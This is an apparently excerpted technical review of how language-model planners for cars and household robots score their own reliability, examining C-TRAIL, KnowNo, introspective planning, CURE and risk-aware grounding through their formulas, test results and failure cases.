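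Larger models are sensitive to wording, which is a different weakness. When Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and reworded the question about confidence without changing its meaning, the reported confidence crossed a threshold of 0.8 for between 4% and 9% of the answers. A designer who sets such a threshold has to measure it with the exact prompt the machine will use.

Calibration can also fail when the questions change. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* takes the majority answer and averages the confidence stated in the replies that gave it. In that 2026 study, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 17.6 percentage points on questions like those in training and 30.5 on unfamiliar ones. An extra stage of training reduced the gaps to 9.7 and 18.2 points.

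In Yin and colleagues' tests, estimators trained on the results of robot tasks did better than any of the model's own signals. CURE's correlation with success was 0.45 in the kitchen and 0.64 on the tabletop. It learns from plans that succeeded and failed, so it uses evidence that the language model's replies don't contain. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that it needs new training for each set of tasks and that its scores need calibrating before a designer can read them as success rates.

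### Mistakes that different models share

C-TRAIL could send its prompt to five different models instead of five times to one, but the models may share errors, as Samani and Atkeson warn. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors, so replacing weak models with strong ones may make the remaining mistakes harder to detect.

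Majority voting can do worse than using one good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compares 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, against 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting gives no way to tell which one.

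Language models also make correlated errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measures correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable because an unlikely event surprises everyone, but this also applies to human forecasters.

A position sensor and a language model make different kinds of mistakes. The sensor may misjudge a distance in heavy rain, but it is unlikely to repeat a mistake that the model learned from text. If both place the van behind the car, that is therefore better evidence than a fifth reply from the same model. If they disagree, the planner can flag that relation for checking.

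## C-TRAIL lets the score steer its search and updates it after each action

C-TRAIL's planner runs 50 simulations before each decision, and the trust score sets how strongly the language model's suggested actions steer them. Some earlier planners for household robots also combined a language model with Monte Carlo tree search, but they gave the model the same influence whether its answers were good or bad.

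### Earlier searches with a fixed influence

Zhao, Lee and Hsu (2023), in *Large Language Models as Commonsense Knowledge for Large-Scale Task Planning*, gave a language model two jobs. Their planner asks the model several times where objects are likely to be and uses the answers as a prior over locations, much as CoCo-TAMP does. It also asks several times what the robot should do next. The share of replies that suggest an action then enters a selection rule called PUCT:

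score = average result so far + c × share of replies × √N ÷ (1 + n)

N and n count simulations, as in the UCT formula. When all the replies suggest the same action, that action's bonus after 100 simulations is 0.91c if 10 of the simulations began with it and 0.20c if 50 did. The constant c doesn't change with the reliability of the replies. An example command in the team's released code, *llm-mcts* (2023), sets c to 24 and runs 100 simulations.

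In simulated household tasks, giving the model both jobs worked better than giving it either one alone. Zhao and colleagues also explain why it can be better to ask a model for facts than for decisions. For a traveller planning flights among 100 cities, a complete table of which flight to take next needs 9,900 entries, one for every pair of present city and destination. If each city has ten direct flights, a list of flights has only 1,000 entries, and a search program can work out the routes from it. In their flight test, searching over the model's list of flights did better than asking the model for the next flight.

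However, the same error can affect both jobs. If the model wrongly expects the apple to be in the fridge, it will probably suggest opening the fridge, and the apple will be there in most simulations, so the search confirms the mistake. *Doubly Robust Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) kept both jobs but, in some tests, split them between GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Using two models from the same company may reduce this problem but is unlikely to remove it. C-TRAIL is less prone to it because its simulations use a model of how vehicles move rather than the language model's predictions.

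*Large Language Models as Common-Sense Heuristics* (Borro, Riddle and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that doesn't simulate outcomes. The program gives GPT-4o mini a list of the actions possible in the current state, carries out the one the model chooses, and repeats. The resulting plans can always run, but the program has no scores that could favor another action over a bad choice. It completed 41% of its attempts at ten household tasks, and 69% when the model first wrote a rough plan as a guide. ProgPrompt, an earlier system, completed 47%.

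### From five replies to a choice of action

C-TRAIL takes the suggested actions from the same five replies that it uses for the trust score. It gives each of the five possible actions a strength:

strength = (share of replies suggesting the action + 0.1) × (1 + 1.5 × trust score)

The 0.1 ensures that an action no reply suggests still has some strength. C-TRAIL then uses the strengths to draw a prior at random from a Dirichlet distribution. Each draw is a set of probabilities, one per action, that add up to 1. On average, an action's probability equals its strength divided by the total of all the strengths, and a larger total keeps the draws closer to that average. C-TRAIL draws one prior for each planning step and uses it in all 50 simulations:

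score = average result so far + trust score × prior × √N ÷ (1 + n)

After the last simulation, the car performs the action that the search tried most often.

In an invented example, four replies suggest slowing down and one suggests turning left. The strengths give slowing down an average prior of 60%, turning left 20%, and the other three actions about 7% each. The table shows the search after 25 simulations that use these averages instead of a random draw.

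| Action | Simulations | Average result | Average prior | Score at trust 0.89 | Score at trust 0.43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 12 | 0.62 | 7% | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Slow down | 8 | 0.45 | 60% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Turn left | 3 | 0.40 | 20% | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Speed up | 1 | 0.30 | 7% | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Turn right | 1 | 0.20 | 7% | 0.35 | 0.27 |

With a trust score of 0.89, the next simulation tests slowing down, as most of the replies suggested. At 0.43, it tests carrying on, because that action has the best results so far. Lower trust therefore reduces the model's influence, as Cui and colleagues intended.

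The size of this effect depends on the scale of the rewards, which the paper doesn't give. If each of ten simulated steps could earn a reward of up to 1, the average results could reach 9.6, and a bonus of 0.3 would rarely change the choice.

### Low trust makes the search greedier

Cui and colleagues also claim that low trust flattens the prior and makes the search explore more, but their printed equations imply nearly the opposite.

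The trust score multiplies every action's strength by the same number, which cancels out when the strengths are divided by their total. Slowing down therefore has an average prior of 60% at any level of trust. Lower trust makes the draws vary more. When the trust score falls from 0.89 to 0.43, the chance that a draw gives slowing down less than 20% rises from about 5% to about 9%.

Individual draws also become less even as the trust score falls. Two actions picked independently using the probabilities in the same draw would match 54% of the time at a trust score of 0.89 and 58% at 0.43, compared with 20% for a flat prior. Each search uses a single draw, so the extra variation between draws makes the car's decisions less consistent from one step to the next but doesn't broaden any one search.

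The trust score also multiplies the whole exploration term. In the standard UCT rule, which *SYMPHONY* (2026) also describes for planners that use language models, the bonus for rarely tried actions doesn't depend on a model's suggestions. In C-TRAIL, the bonus shrinks as trust falls, and at zero trust the search repeats whichever action has the best average value.

This matters most for actions that none of the replies suggest. An untried action starts with an average result of zero, so the search tries it only if its bonus exceeds the score of the best action so far. With the average prior of 7%, the bonus for an untried action reaches 0.42 by the last of the 50 simulations if the trust score is 0.89, but only 0.20 if it is 0.43. If some other action averages 0.3, a planner with low trust will never simulate the untried one. Should the model have overlooked a stopped car, the untried action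 could be braking. (The problem disappears if everything tried so far has a negative average, because an untried action then looks better.)

A designer who wants low trust to increase exploration could mix the suggestions with a uniform prior, as in the discount for CoCo-TAMP's room probabilities:

prior = trust score × average prior from the replies + (1 − trust score) ÷ 5

This prior would replace the random draw, and the trust score would no longer multiply the exploration term. At zero trust, every action in the table would have a prior of 20%, and the next simulation would try speeding up, which the search has tried only once. C-TRAIL's own rule would instead select carrying on for a thirteenth time.

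This account is based on the printed equations, which seem incomplete, and the released code may work differently. The equations use the reported relations to build an encoded description of the scene, but this description does not appear in the formulas for the strengths or the scores. Yet when Cui and colleagues changed only the relations' weights in the description, success on the highway fell by 16 percentage points. They also say that training can teach the encoder to lower its trust, although the trust formula contains nothing the encoder could change. Anyone adopting C-TRAIL should therefore check the code to see what low trust does to the search.

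### Updates after each action

After the car acts, C-TRAIL receives the vehicles' new positions and a reward, which is low after a collision or an uncomfortable manoeuvre. It recomputes the agreement score for each vehicle in view and keeps the old score for any vehicle out of view. It then moves the result towards a neutral value of 0.5:

new agreement score = γ × (recomputed or old score) + (1 − γ) × 0.5

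The reward sets γ, which ranges from 0.95 after a very bad result to 1 after a very good one. C-TRAIL also recomputes the physical score but applies no decay to it.

For a vehicle in view, the reward has little effect on the score. If all five replies agree on a relation, its recomputed score is 1.0, and a crash lowers it only to 0.975. The same crash raises a doubtful relation's score from 0.31 to 0.32, because decay towards 0.5 raises low scores. The formula also applies the same γ to every vehicle, regardless of which relation caused the crash.

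The decay accumulates slowly, and only for vehicles out of view. A score of 1.0 takes at least 14 steps to fall to 0.75, which would be more than a minute in a real car planning every 5 to 10 seconds, as Cui and colleagues intend. A hidden van travelling 5 m/s faster than the car would gain more than 300 m on it in that time, so the relation "left behind" could become false long before its score fell much.

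These formulas help explain why the trust score fell from 0.87 to 0.43 in the test with random wrong relations. Even if each of the six steps earned the worst possible reward, decay alone would lower the score only to about 0.77. Most of the fall must have come from the recomputed scores, since random errors make the five replies disagree.

Cui and colleagues describe the fall as a self-correcting safety behaviour, but for this test they report only the trust score, not how well the car drove. They also describe replacing only the relations. If the suggested actions were unchanged, the planner gave less weight to suggestions that may still have been good.

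C-TRAIL also smooths the strengths of the actions over time:

new strength = 0.7 × old strength + 0.3 × freshly computed strength

Suppose all five replies have long recommended carrying on. Then a vehicle ahead brakes, and all five recommend slowing down. If the trust score stays the same, the average prior changes as follows.

| Planning steps since the change | Carry on | Slow down |
|---|---|---|
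| 0 | 73% | 7% |
| 1 | 53% | 27% |
| 2 | 39% | 41% |

The first new prior still favours carrying on, although the simulation results can override it. The delay is one second in the tests, where each step lasts one second, but on the road it would be one planning cycle, or 5 to 10 seconds.

Smoothing gives the trust score some influence on the average prior. If trust fell from 0.89 to 0.43 as the replies changed, the new suggestions would be weighted at 23% instead of 30%. The lower weight protects the car from a sudden bad suggestion, but also makes it slower to follow a good one.

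A smoothing rate of 0.3 gave the best results in all four simulated settings. On the highway, success was 84.5% at a rate of 0.1, 88.3% at 0.3 and 78.2% at 0.9. Cui and colleagues compared the rates in the same settings as their main tests, so 0.3 may not be the best rate in other traffic.

### Driving tests

Cui and colleagues tested C-TRAIL in the Highway-env simulator and on highD and rounD, two datasets of vehicle movements that drones recorded on German motorways and roundabouts. Each run lasted ten one-second steps. They compared C-TRAIL with seven systems, including plain tree search, GRAD (a planner without a language model), and three planners (DiLu, LangMPC and GPT-Driver) that follow a language model's suggestions without scoring their reliability.

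C-TRAIL's main measure, the success rate, has a threshold of 2 m. C-TRAIL says that the measure reflects safety, but the threshold appears to be a distance from a reference path. If so, the measure doesn't show whether the car avoided a crash. A car two metres wide that was 1.9 m off the centre of a four-metre lane would be 0.9 m into the next lane and could still count as successful. A car that safely stayed behind a truck would count as a failure if the reference path overtook the truck. The other vehicles in the recorded traffic also can't react to the tested car.

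The table compares C-TRAIL, using GPT-4o, with LangMPC. "Familiar" traffic uses the standard settings. "Changed" traffic has 50% higher vehicle density and, in some highway and merging runs, a fifth lane.

| Setting | C-TRAIL, familiar | C-TRAIL, changed | LangMPC, familiar | LangMPC, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 88.3% | 86.8% | 70.8% | 61.5% |
| Merging | 87.1% | 85.5% | 66.7% | 59.8% |
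| Roundabout | 85.2% | 84.3% | 63.5% | 56.5% |
| Intersection | 84.2% | 82.1% | 59.8% | 53.2% |
| Recorded motorway | 85.7% | 83.2% | 67.2% | 58.0% |
| Recorded roundabout | 83.0% | 81.6% | 60.8% | 53.2% |

In familiar simulated traffic, C-TRAIL's success rate was on average 17 percentage points higher than that of DiLu, the strongest of the other systems. When the traffic changed, C-TRAIL's rate fell by only 1.7 points, compared with 8.4 for DiLu. Plain tree search had a 22.3% success rate on the changed highway. However, denser traffic and an extra lane are mild changes, and the tests didn't include roadworks, rain or an unfamiliar kind of junction.

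Averages can hide very bad runs. At the intersection, C-TRAIL succeeded in 84.2% of runs, but its final position was off by 3.05 m on average. If success means finishing within 2 m of the reference, the failed runs must have finished at least 8.6 m away on average.

The choice of language model made little difference. C-TRAIL averaged 84.9% across the four simulated settings with GPT-3.5 and 86.2% with GPT-4o, though the GPT-3.5 version did slightly better at the roundabout. The rest of the system must therefore account for most of C-TRAIL's advantage over the other planners.

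In a harder test, 30% of the other vehicles suddenly cut in less than 15 m away.

| Setting | System | Normal traffic | With cut-ins | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | C-TRAIL | 88.3% | 79.6% | 8.7 |
| Highway | DiLu | 73.2% | 58.4% | 14.8 |
| Highway | GRAD | 31.2% | 22.5% | 8.7 |
| Roundabout | C-TRAIL | 85.2% | 74.8% | 10.4 |
| Roundabout | DiLu | 68.2% | 52.7% | 15.5 |
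| Roundabout | GRAD | 29.7% | 19.8% | 9.9 |

Cui and colleagues say that C-TRAIL's success rate fell the least. In percentage points, GRAD's fell by the same amount on the highway and slightly less at the roundabout, but GRAD started from a much lower success rate. C-TRAIL still had by far the highest success rates in both settings.

### Removing one part at a time

Cui and colleagues also removed parts of C-TRAIL one at a time. One version used only the current trust score, without smoothing it over time. Another gave every relation full weight, and a third replaced the trust-based action prior with a standard search rule.

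| Version | Highway | Merging | Roundabout | Intersection | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full C-TRAIL | 88.3% | 87.1% | 85.2% | 84.2% | 86.2% |
| No smoothing of trust | 82.3% | 81.0% | 79.8% | 77.6% | 80.2% |
| Full weight for every relation | 72.4% | 70.1% | 68.5% | 65.7% | 69.2% |
| Standard search rule | 63.5% | 60.2% | 58.7% | 55.3% | 59.4% |

When every relation gets full weight, C-TRAIL averages 69.2%, the same as DiLu, so weighting the relations seems to account for all of C-TRAIL's advantage over DiLu. Cui and colleagues conclude that trust matters especially in unfamiliar traffic, where they report a loss of up to 18.5 percentage points without it. But that figure matches the loss at the familiar intersection in this table, from 84.2% to 65.7%.

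The largest loss came from switching to the standard search rule. That switch removes both the model's suggested actions and the trust score that multiplies them, so the result doesn't show whether trust should control exploration. A direct test would keep the suggestions and compare C-TRAIL's selection rule with one that holds the exploration term constant.

Highway success was 82.3% without smoothing and 78.2% at a smoothing rate of 0.9. These results are hard to reconcile, because a rate of 0.9 uses almost only the latest information and should perform much like no smoothing. The two tests may have changed different parts of the update, since one concerned the actions' strengths and the other the trust score.

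Cui and colleagues also measured success as they added each filter on the relations.

| Filter | Correct relations | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 70.7% |
| Physical check only | 75.6% | 79.5% |
| Physical check and agreement | 86.1% | 86.2% |

Success rose with relation accuracy, but this is weak evidence that more accurate relations caused the improvement, because the same scores that filter the relations also control how much influence the suggested actions have.

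### An 18-second plan for a 10-second cycle

On the highway, C-TRAIL takes 18 seconds to make a decision. The language model takes 13.4 of those seconds, the tree search 3.8 and the trust update 0.8. A ten-second run in the simulator therefore takes about three minutes to compute. At the 24 m/s in the published example, a real car would travel over 400 m before the decision was ready. Cui and colleagues specify a new plan every 5 to 10 seconds, so the car would also miss the start of at least one planning cycle.

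The C-TRAIL paper proposes querying the model while the car drives, with a fast controller following the current plan and issuing commands every tenth of a second. This keeps the car under control, but the model's answers are still out of date when they arrive. Storing answers or running a smaller model on board could shorten the wait. If the 13 seconds covers five queries made one after another, running them at the same time could cut that to about three seconds, and the whole decision to about seven.

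When the model is too slow or the trust score is too low, C-TRAIL switches to tree search without the model. Cui and colleagues say this maintains safety, but they don't test it. The closest results are success rates of 55% to 64% with the standard search rule and 22.3% for plain tree search on the changed highway. With a 10-second time limit and 13-second replies, C-TRAIL would use this weaker planner at every step.

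### When the planner drops a warning

Cui and colleagues sort C-TRAIL's failures into three groups. On average, 47.7% were policy errors, in which the search chose badly between conflicting actions. In one case, the car accelerated with a vehicle directly ahead. Another 19% were mapping errors, such as a correct instruction to turn left reaching the simulator as an instruction to carry on. The remaining 33.3% were model errors, in which the planner's description of the traffic was incomplete.

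The most serious model error, for a system that weights relations by trust, is the crash in which C-TRAIL filtered out an approaching vehicle.

Distrusting the relation was a reasonable response to an unreliable answer. The mistake was to treat a doubtful report of a vehicle as evidence that there was no vehicle. Suppose the next lane is occupied 20% of the time. The language model warns of a vehicle in 60% of the cases where there is one and in 30% of the cases where there isn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the lane is occupied after a warning is:

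(0.6 × 0.2) ÷ (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 33%

Even this poor warning raises the estimated risk from 20% to 33%. If the model gave warnings at random, the planner should ignore them and keep its estimate at 20%. An unreliable source is never a reason to reduce the estimate to zero.

C-TRAIL had a better source in its sensors, which supply every vehicle's position before the language model receives the prompt. Its encoding formula adds the trust-weighted relation to the vehicle's own data, so a trust score of zero should remove the relation but keep the vehicle's data. The crash suggests that the software removed that data too, or that the planner needed the relation to detect the danger.

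Cui and colleagues suggest preventing model errors with more conservative trust thresholds and a fallback to fixed rules. A stricter threshold alone would make this kind of crash more likely because it would remove more vehicles. The fallback would need to keep the car out of the lane until a sensor confirmed that the lane was empty, whether the doubtful relation indicated a vehicle or a clear lane.

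## KnowNo asks a person when several actions remain plausible

Unlike a car in traffic, which has to act within seconds, a household robot can usually stop and ask what someone meant. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, which Mullen and Manocha later extended with feasibility scores. In KnowNo, as in their version, the robot acts alone only if exactly one proposed action passes a threshold. The designer sets this threshold using instructions whose correct actions are already known.

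### From an instruction to a short list

The model receives the instruction, a list of the objects in view and a few examples, and writes four different next steps. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", shuffles all five and asks the model for the letter of the correct one. It then reads the probability the model assigns to each letter and drops every option below a threshold. The example below uses invented probabilities and a threshold of 0.22.

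| Instruction | Option | Probability | Stays on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bring me the Coke" | Pick up the Coke | 0.83 | Yes |
| | Pick up the Sprite | 0.07 | No |
| | An option not listed here | 0.05 | No |
| | Put the Coke in the bin | 0.03 | No |
| | Pick up the sponge | 0.02 | No |
| "Place the bowl in the microwave" | Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.51 | Yes |
| | Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.34 | Yes |
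| | An option not listed here | 0.08 | No |
| | Put the plastic bowl on the stove | 0.04 | No |
| | Put the metal bowl on the stove | 0.03 | No |

The robot fetches the Coke without asking. For the second instruction, it asks the person which bowl to use.

### Setting the threshold from solved examples

KnowNo sets the threshold by conformal prediction. Suppose the designer has 100 solved examples and permits an error rate of 15%. Each example gets a score:

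score = 1 − probability the model gave to the correct action

The designer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at this position, rounded up:

position = (number of examples + 1) × (1 − permitted error rate) = 101 × 0.85 = 85.85

That is the 86th smallest score. If it is 0.78, the robot keeps every action whose probability is at least 1 − 0.78 = 0.22.

This works because a new instruction from the same source brings the number of scores to 101 and, barring ties, its score is equally likely to hold any rank among them. The probability that it ranks among the lowest 86 is 86/101, or 85.1%. When it does, it is no larger than the 86th smallest of the original 100 scores, so the correct action passes the threshold.

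This argument doesn't require the model to be accurate or well calibrated. A worse model gives correct actions lower probabilities, which lowers the threshold, so more options stay on the list and the robot asks more often. A smaller permitted error rate requires more examples, though. At 1%, the designer needs at least 99, because with fewer the formula gives a position beyond the last example.

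For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues score each example by the lowest probability the model gave to a correct action at any step. If the correct actions had probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8, the example's score is 0.3. The 85% then applies to the whole task. If it applied to each step, and errors were independent, a five-step task would be done correctly only 44% of the time.

### What the 85% covers

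If new situations come from the same distribution as the calibration examples, the list will contain the correct action at least 85% of the time. This is an average over both the new situations and the possible sets of calibration examples, so the rate for a particular set can be lower. With 100 examples, about one set in a hundred gives a rate below 76%. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 examples and a stricter threshold, to be 99% sure that their own set reaches the target rate. For a 15% error limit, this means calibrating as if the limit were about 11%.

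The guarantee applies to the average over all instructions, so it can hold even when the list usually omits the correct action for a rare type of instruction. Suppose one instruction in 20 concerns medicine, and the list contains the correct action for 10% of these and 89% of the others. The average is 0.95 × 89% + 0.05 × 10% = 85%, which meets the guarantee, although the list omits the correct action for 90% of the medicine instructions. The designer could set a separate threshold for medicine, but only with enough solved examples of that type.

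The guarantee may not hold in a new home. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, a person tells the robot to put the soda in the drawer, and only the top drawer stays on the list although there is also a middle one. The person did mean the top drawer, but Ren and colleagues attribute the short list to the model's bias towards top drawers. Suppose 20% of instructions are like this one, and people in the first home mean each drawer half the time. The bias then causes errors on 10% of all instructions. If other mistakes add 5%, the robot just meets a 15% error limit. In a new home where the family always means the middle drawer, the error rate rises to 25%, and the robot gives no sign of a problem because it doesn't ask.

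The fifth option covers instructions for which none of the four candidates is correct. For example, the family might keep its soda in the garage when the model has proposed only drawers and bins. If the model gives "an option not listed here" a probability of 0.30, that option stays on the list and the person can name the garage. If the model gives it 0.05 and the top drawer 0.80, the robot puts the soda in the drawer without asking. The 15% limit accounts for such errors only at the rate they occurred in the calibration examples.

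The guarantee also assumes that the list of objects is complete, that the robot can carry out the chosen action, and that the person picks the correct action whenever it is among the options.

### KnowNo's tests

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo with the model PaLM 2 on two physical robots. One sorted toy food by a simulated person's tastes after reading only some of them, and its target was 75% correct plans. The other handled objects in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%. A simpler method, Simple Set, adds options in order of probability until their probabilities sum to a chosen total. Ren and colleagues tuned that total so both methods would produce the same number of correct plans.

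| Test | Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Tasks with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting food | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting food | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met both targets for correct plans, but a person had to answer questions in two thirds of the kitchen tasks and nearly all the sorting tasks. Many instructions were deliberately vague, so a robot in a real home might ask less often. The robot completed fewer than 85% of the kitchen tasks because its physical actions worked only about 86% of the time, and the calibration doesn't account for physical failures.

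In a simulated test with coloured blocks and bowls, also with a target of 85%, how often KnowNo asked for help depended on the kind of vagueness. It asked for help on 18% of instructions with unusual names for objects or colours, 69% with vague directions such as "next to", and 79% with vague numbers such as "a few". When Ren and colleagues scored whole sentences instead of single letters, these figures rose to 32%, 82% and 100%. The increase was largest where the options varied most in length, which is consistent with the bias against long labels in SayCan.

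GPT-3.5, a worse model than PaLM 2, favoured options D and E over A and B, whatever they contained. With GPT-3.5, KnowNo still produced correct plans in 87% of the kitchen scenarios, but it needed help in 86% of them, compared with 67% with PaLM 2.

### Introspective planning reduces needless questions

KnowNo's success measure can count a badly chosen question as a success. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) gives the example of a request for soda that leaves Coke, Sprite and an apple on the list. This counts as a success because the list includes the correct drink, even though asking about the apple makes no sense.

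Their method gives the model solved examples with explanations. People first mark the valid options for a set of past instructions, and the model explains why they are valid. For each new instruction, the software retrieves the three most similar cases and puts their explanations in the prompt, and the model uses them to reason about the new options. The model can then either name the valid options directly or supply probabilities for a conformal threshold.

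The table gives results for GPT-4 Turbo, now several generations old, on 200 kitchen instructions that included safety problems. The conformal methods had a target of 85%.

| Measure | KnowNo | Introspective, conformal | Introspective, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct action on the list | 84.5% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| Instructions with a question | 77.5% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
| Clear instructions with a needless question | 51.3% | 6.4% | 0% |
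| Wrong or overconfident when not asking | 35.3% | 21.6% | 3.8% |
| List contains exactly the valid options | 37.5% | 58.0% | 93.0% |

KnowNo asked questions about half of the instructions that were already clear, and introspective planning almost eliminated these questions. The 35.3% rate is more worrying because nobody checks the robot's choice in those cases. The guarantee doesn't limit this rate. For example, a robot that asks about 75% of instructions and always gets those right could be wrong on 60% of the rest and still succeed on 85% overall.

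The direct version did best on every measure except the number of questions, but it doesn't guarantee a success rate. Its success rate is higher partly because conformal calibration aims for 85% and no more. Some of introspective planning's advantage over KnowNo may come from extra human input, since its library of explanations used 400 labelled tasks. The library and the calibration examples need to be separate, because a model that could retrieve the stored answer to a calibration task would look better than it is on new tasks.

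The contents of the list matter most when an option is dangerous. On instructions chosen for their safety risks, KnowNo's list included an unsafe option 64% of the time, compared with 6% for direct introspective planning. Someone in a hurry could pick an unsafe option, such as the metal bowl, from the list. On 100 instructions with unfamiliar scenes and objects, KnowNo's list contained the correct action 85% of the time with GPT-4 Turbo and 80% with GPT-3.5. These results are reassuring only for small changes, because the scenes came from the same kind of kitchen.

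### CURE adds the causes of uncertainty together

CURE, the method from Yin and colleagues that learns from the results of robot tasks, combines its separate estimates in a single number. Unfamiliarity is the error from random network distillation. With the settings that Yin and colleagues used, the formula is:

uncertainty = 1 − (1 − 0.6 × ambiguity) × chance of success + 30 × unfamiliarity

Here are three invented tasks with the same estimated chance of success.

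| Task | Ambiguity | Chance of success | Unfamiliarity | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and familiar | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.002 | 0.21 |
| Ambiguous and familiar | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.002 | 0.65 |
| Clear and unfamiliar | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.020 | 0.75 |

Asking a question would help with the second task but not the third, for which the robot may need practice or a different tool. The total falls in the same range for both tasks, so a robot that uses only the total can't tell which response is suitable. A designer can instead use the ambiguity estimate to decide when the robot should ask and the other two estimates to decide when it should stop. The total can also exceed 1, so it isn't a probability of failure.

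Yin and colleagues measured how much success improved as the robot sought help with its most uncertain tasks first. CURE scored 0.53 in the kitchen and 0.73 on the tabletop, compared with KnowNo's 0.40 and 0.35 (higher is better). However, KnowNo produces a list of options, not an uncertainty value, so they represented it only by the probability of its top option. The comparison shows that CURE ranks tasks better, but it doesn't test KnowNo's threshold, and CURE has no guarantee comparable to KnowNo's.

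### Risk-aware grounding can also refuse

A robot should refuse some instructions rather than offer a list of options, such as an instruction to go to a piano that isn't in the home. Sobczak, Keleşoğlu and Nowak (2026), in *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning*, have a language model compare each instruction with a map and write three scores from 0 to 1. Ambiguity is high when several objects fit, as with "go to the chair". Hallucination, which here describes the instruction rather than the model's answer, is high when the target doesn't exist. Conflict is high when the target exists but not as described, as when the instruction mentions a fridge in the bedroom but the fridge is in another room.

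The software then applies these rules in order:

1. Refuse if hallucination is above 0.80 or conflict is above 0.85.
2. Ask if ambiguity is above 0.40.
3. Otherwise compute risk = 0.3 × ambiguity + 0.4 × hallucination + 0.3 × conflict. Act if this is at most 0.30, ask if it is at most 0.70, and refuse if it is higher.

For the piano, a hallucination score of 0.9 and zeros for the others give an average risk of only 0.36, which would lead to a question. The first rule catches the problem before the scores are averaged. With these settings, the third rule can never reach its final refusal, because the highest risk that gets past the first two rules is 0.695.

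Sobczak and colleagues tested the method on 206 instructions in one simulated apartment, using GPT-5.4-mini throughout. They compared it with a simple planner that worked from a list of objects and a planner that could look things up on the map. The first five rows show how often each system correctly chose to act, ask or refuse.

| Kind of instruction | Simple planner | Planner with map tools | Risk-aware |
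|---|---|---|---|
| One destination | 97% | 100% | 91% |
| Several destinations | 93% | 79% | 72% |
| Ambiguous | 78% | 59% | 88% |
| Missing target | 68% | 93% | 83% |
| Conflicting description | 87% | 87% | 97% |
| All decisions | 85.0% | 82.0% | 84.0% |
| Correct plan for several destinations | 80% | 66% | 43% |

The risk-aware method spotted four more of the 41 ambiguous instructions and three more of the 30 conflicts than the simple planner did. However, it asked about or refused 28% of the valid instructions with several destinations, and it made two fewer correct decisions overall.

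Separate scores let the robot give a useful reason for stopping, such as "there is no piano". But the thresholds came from a small set of trials and have no conformal guarantee, and the scores are a language model's own judgments. Ordinary software could check whether the map contains a piano, which may explain why the planner with map tools did best when the target was missing.

### The cost of asking, and the person's mistakes

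KnowNo uses the same threshold whether a mistake means the wrong soda or a fire in the microwave. Samani and Atkeson describe a more general rule from research on sharing control between people and machines, which hands over a decision when the expected improvement outweighs the cost and delay. In its simplest form, the robot asks if:

(person's accuracy − model's accuracy) × cost of a mistake > cost of asking

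Suppose the person is right 95% of the time and a question costs one minute.

| Possible mistake | Model's accuracy | Cost of the mistake | Expected saving from asking | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong soda | 90% | 5 minutes | 0.25 minutes | No |
| Wrong soda | 60% | 5 minutes | 1.75 minutes | Yes |
| Metal bowl in the microwave | 90% | 500 minutes | 25 minutes | Yes |

If the model gave its top option 90% in the first and third cases, KnowNo would act without asking in both, because no other option could reach 22%. The cost rule distinguishes the two cases, but it needs a well-calibrated probability for the individual action, which conformal prediction doesn't provide. A compromise is to calibrate dangerous actions separately, with a much lower permitted error rate. Actions that could cause serious harm still need a check that doesn't depend on the model's confidence.

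The guarantee also depends on the person's accuracy. Suppose the robot acts alone and correctly on 25% of instructions, and on another 60% it asks for help and includes the correct action in its list of options. Together these make up the promised 85%. If the person picks the wrong option one time in ten, the 60% becomes 54% and overall success falls to 79%. Ren and colleagues assumed faithful answers, so their results don't show how often tired or distracted people choose the wrong option.

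When a task has several steps and more than one acceptable action at each, the proof of KnowNo's guarantee requires the person to choose the acceptable action that the model ranked highest. Ren and colleagues show the options in that order and tell the person to take the first suitable one. A person who chooses another acceptable action may lead the robot into a sequence that the calibration didn't cover, where the guarantee doesn't apply.

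### When token probabilities are unavailable

KnowNo needs the probability of each answer letter, which some model providers don't expose. Conformal prediction can use any numerical score, so the designer could instead ask the question 20 times and count how often the model picks each option. Ren and colleagues tried a version of this, without conformal calibration, by varying the examples in the prompt. It worked well when they permitted more errors, but took 20 times as much computation.

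In some scenarios, the correct action received no votes. With 100 calibration examples and a 15% error rate, 15 such cases would be enough to make the 86th smallest score equal to 1. The threshold would then be zero, so every option would stay on the list and the robot would ask for help every time.

The model could also write the list of plausible options itself. With PaLM 2, this succeeded only 35% of the time on vague directions, and the designer had no way to set the error rate. GPT-4 Turbo did better in Liang and colleagues' tests, where its list from a simple prompt was exactly right 73.5% of the time, compared with 37.5% for KnowNo. Asking the model to give each option a percentage would again provide a score to calibrate, but that score can change with the wording of the question.

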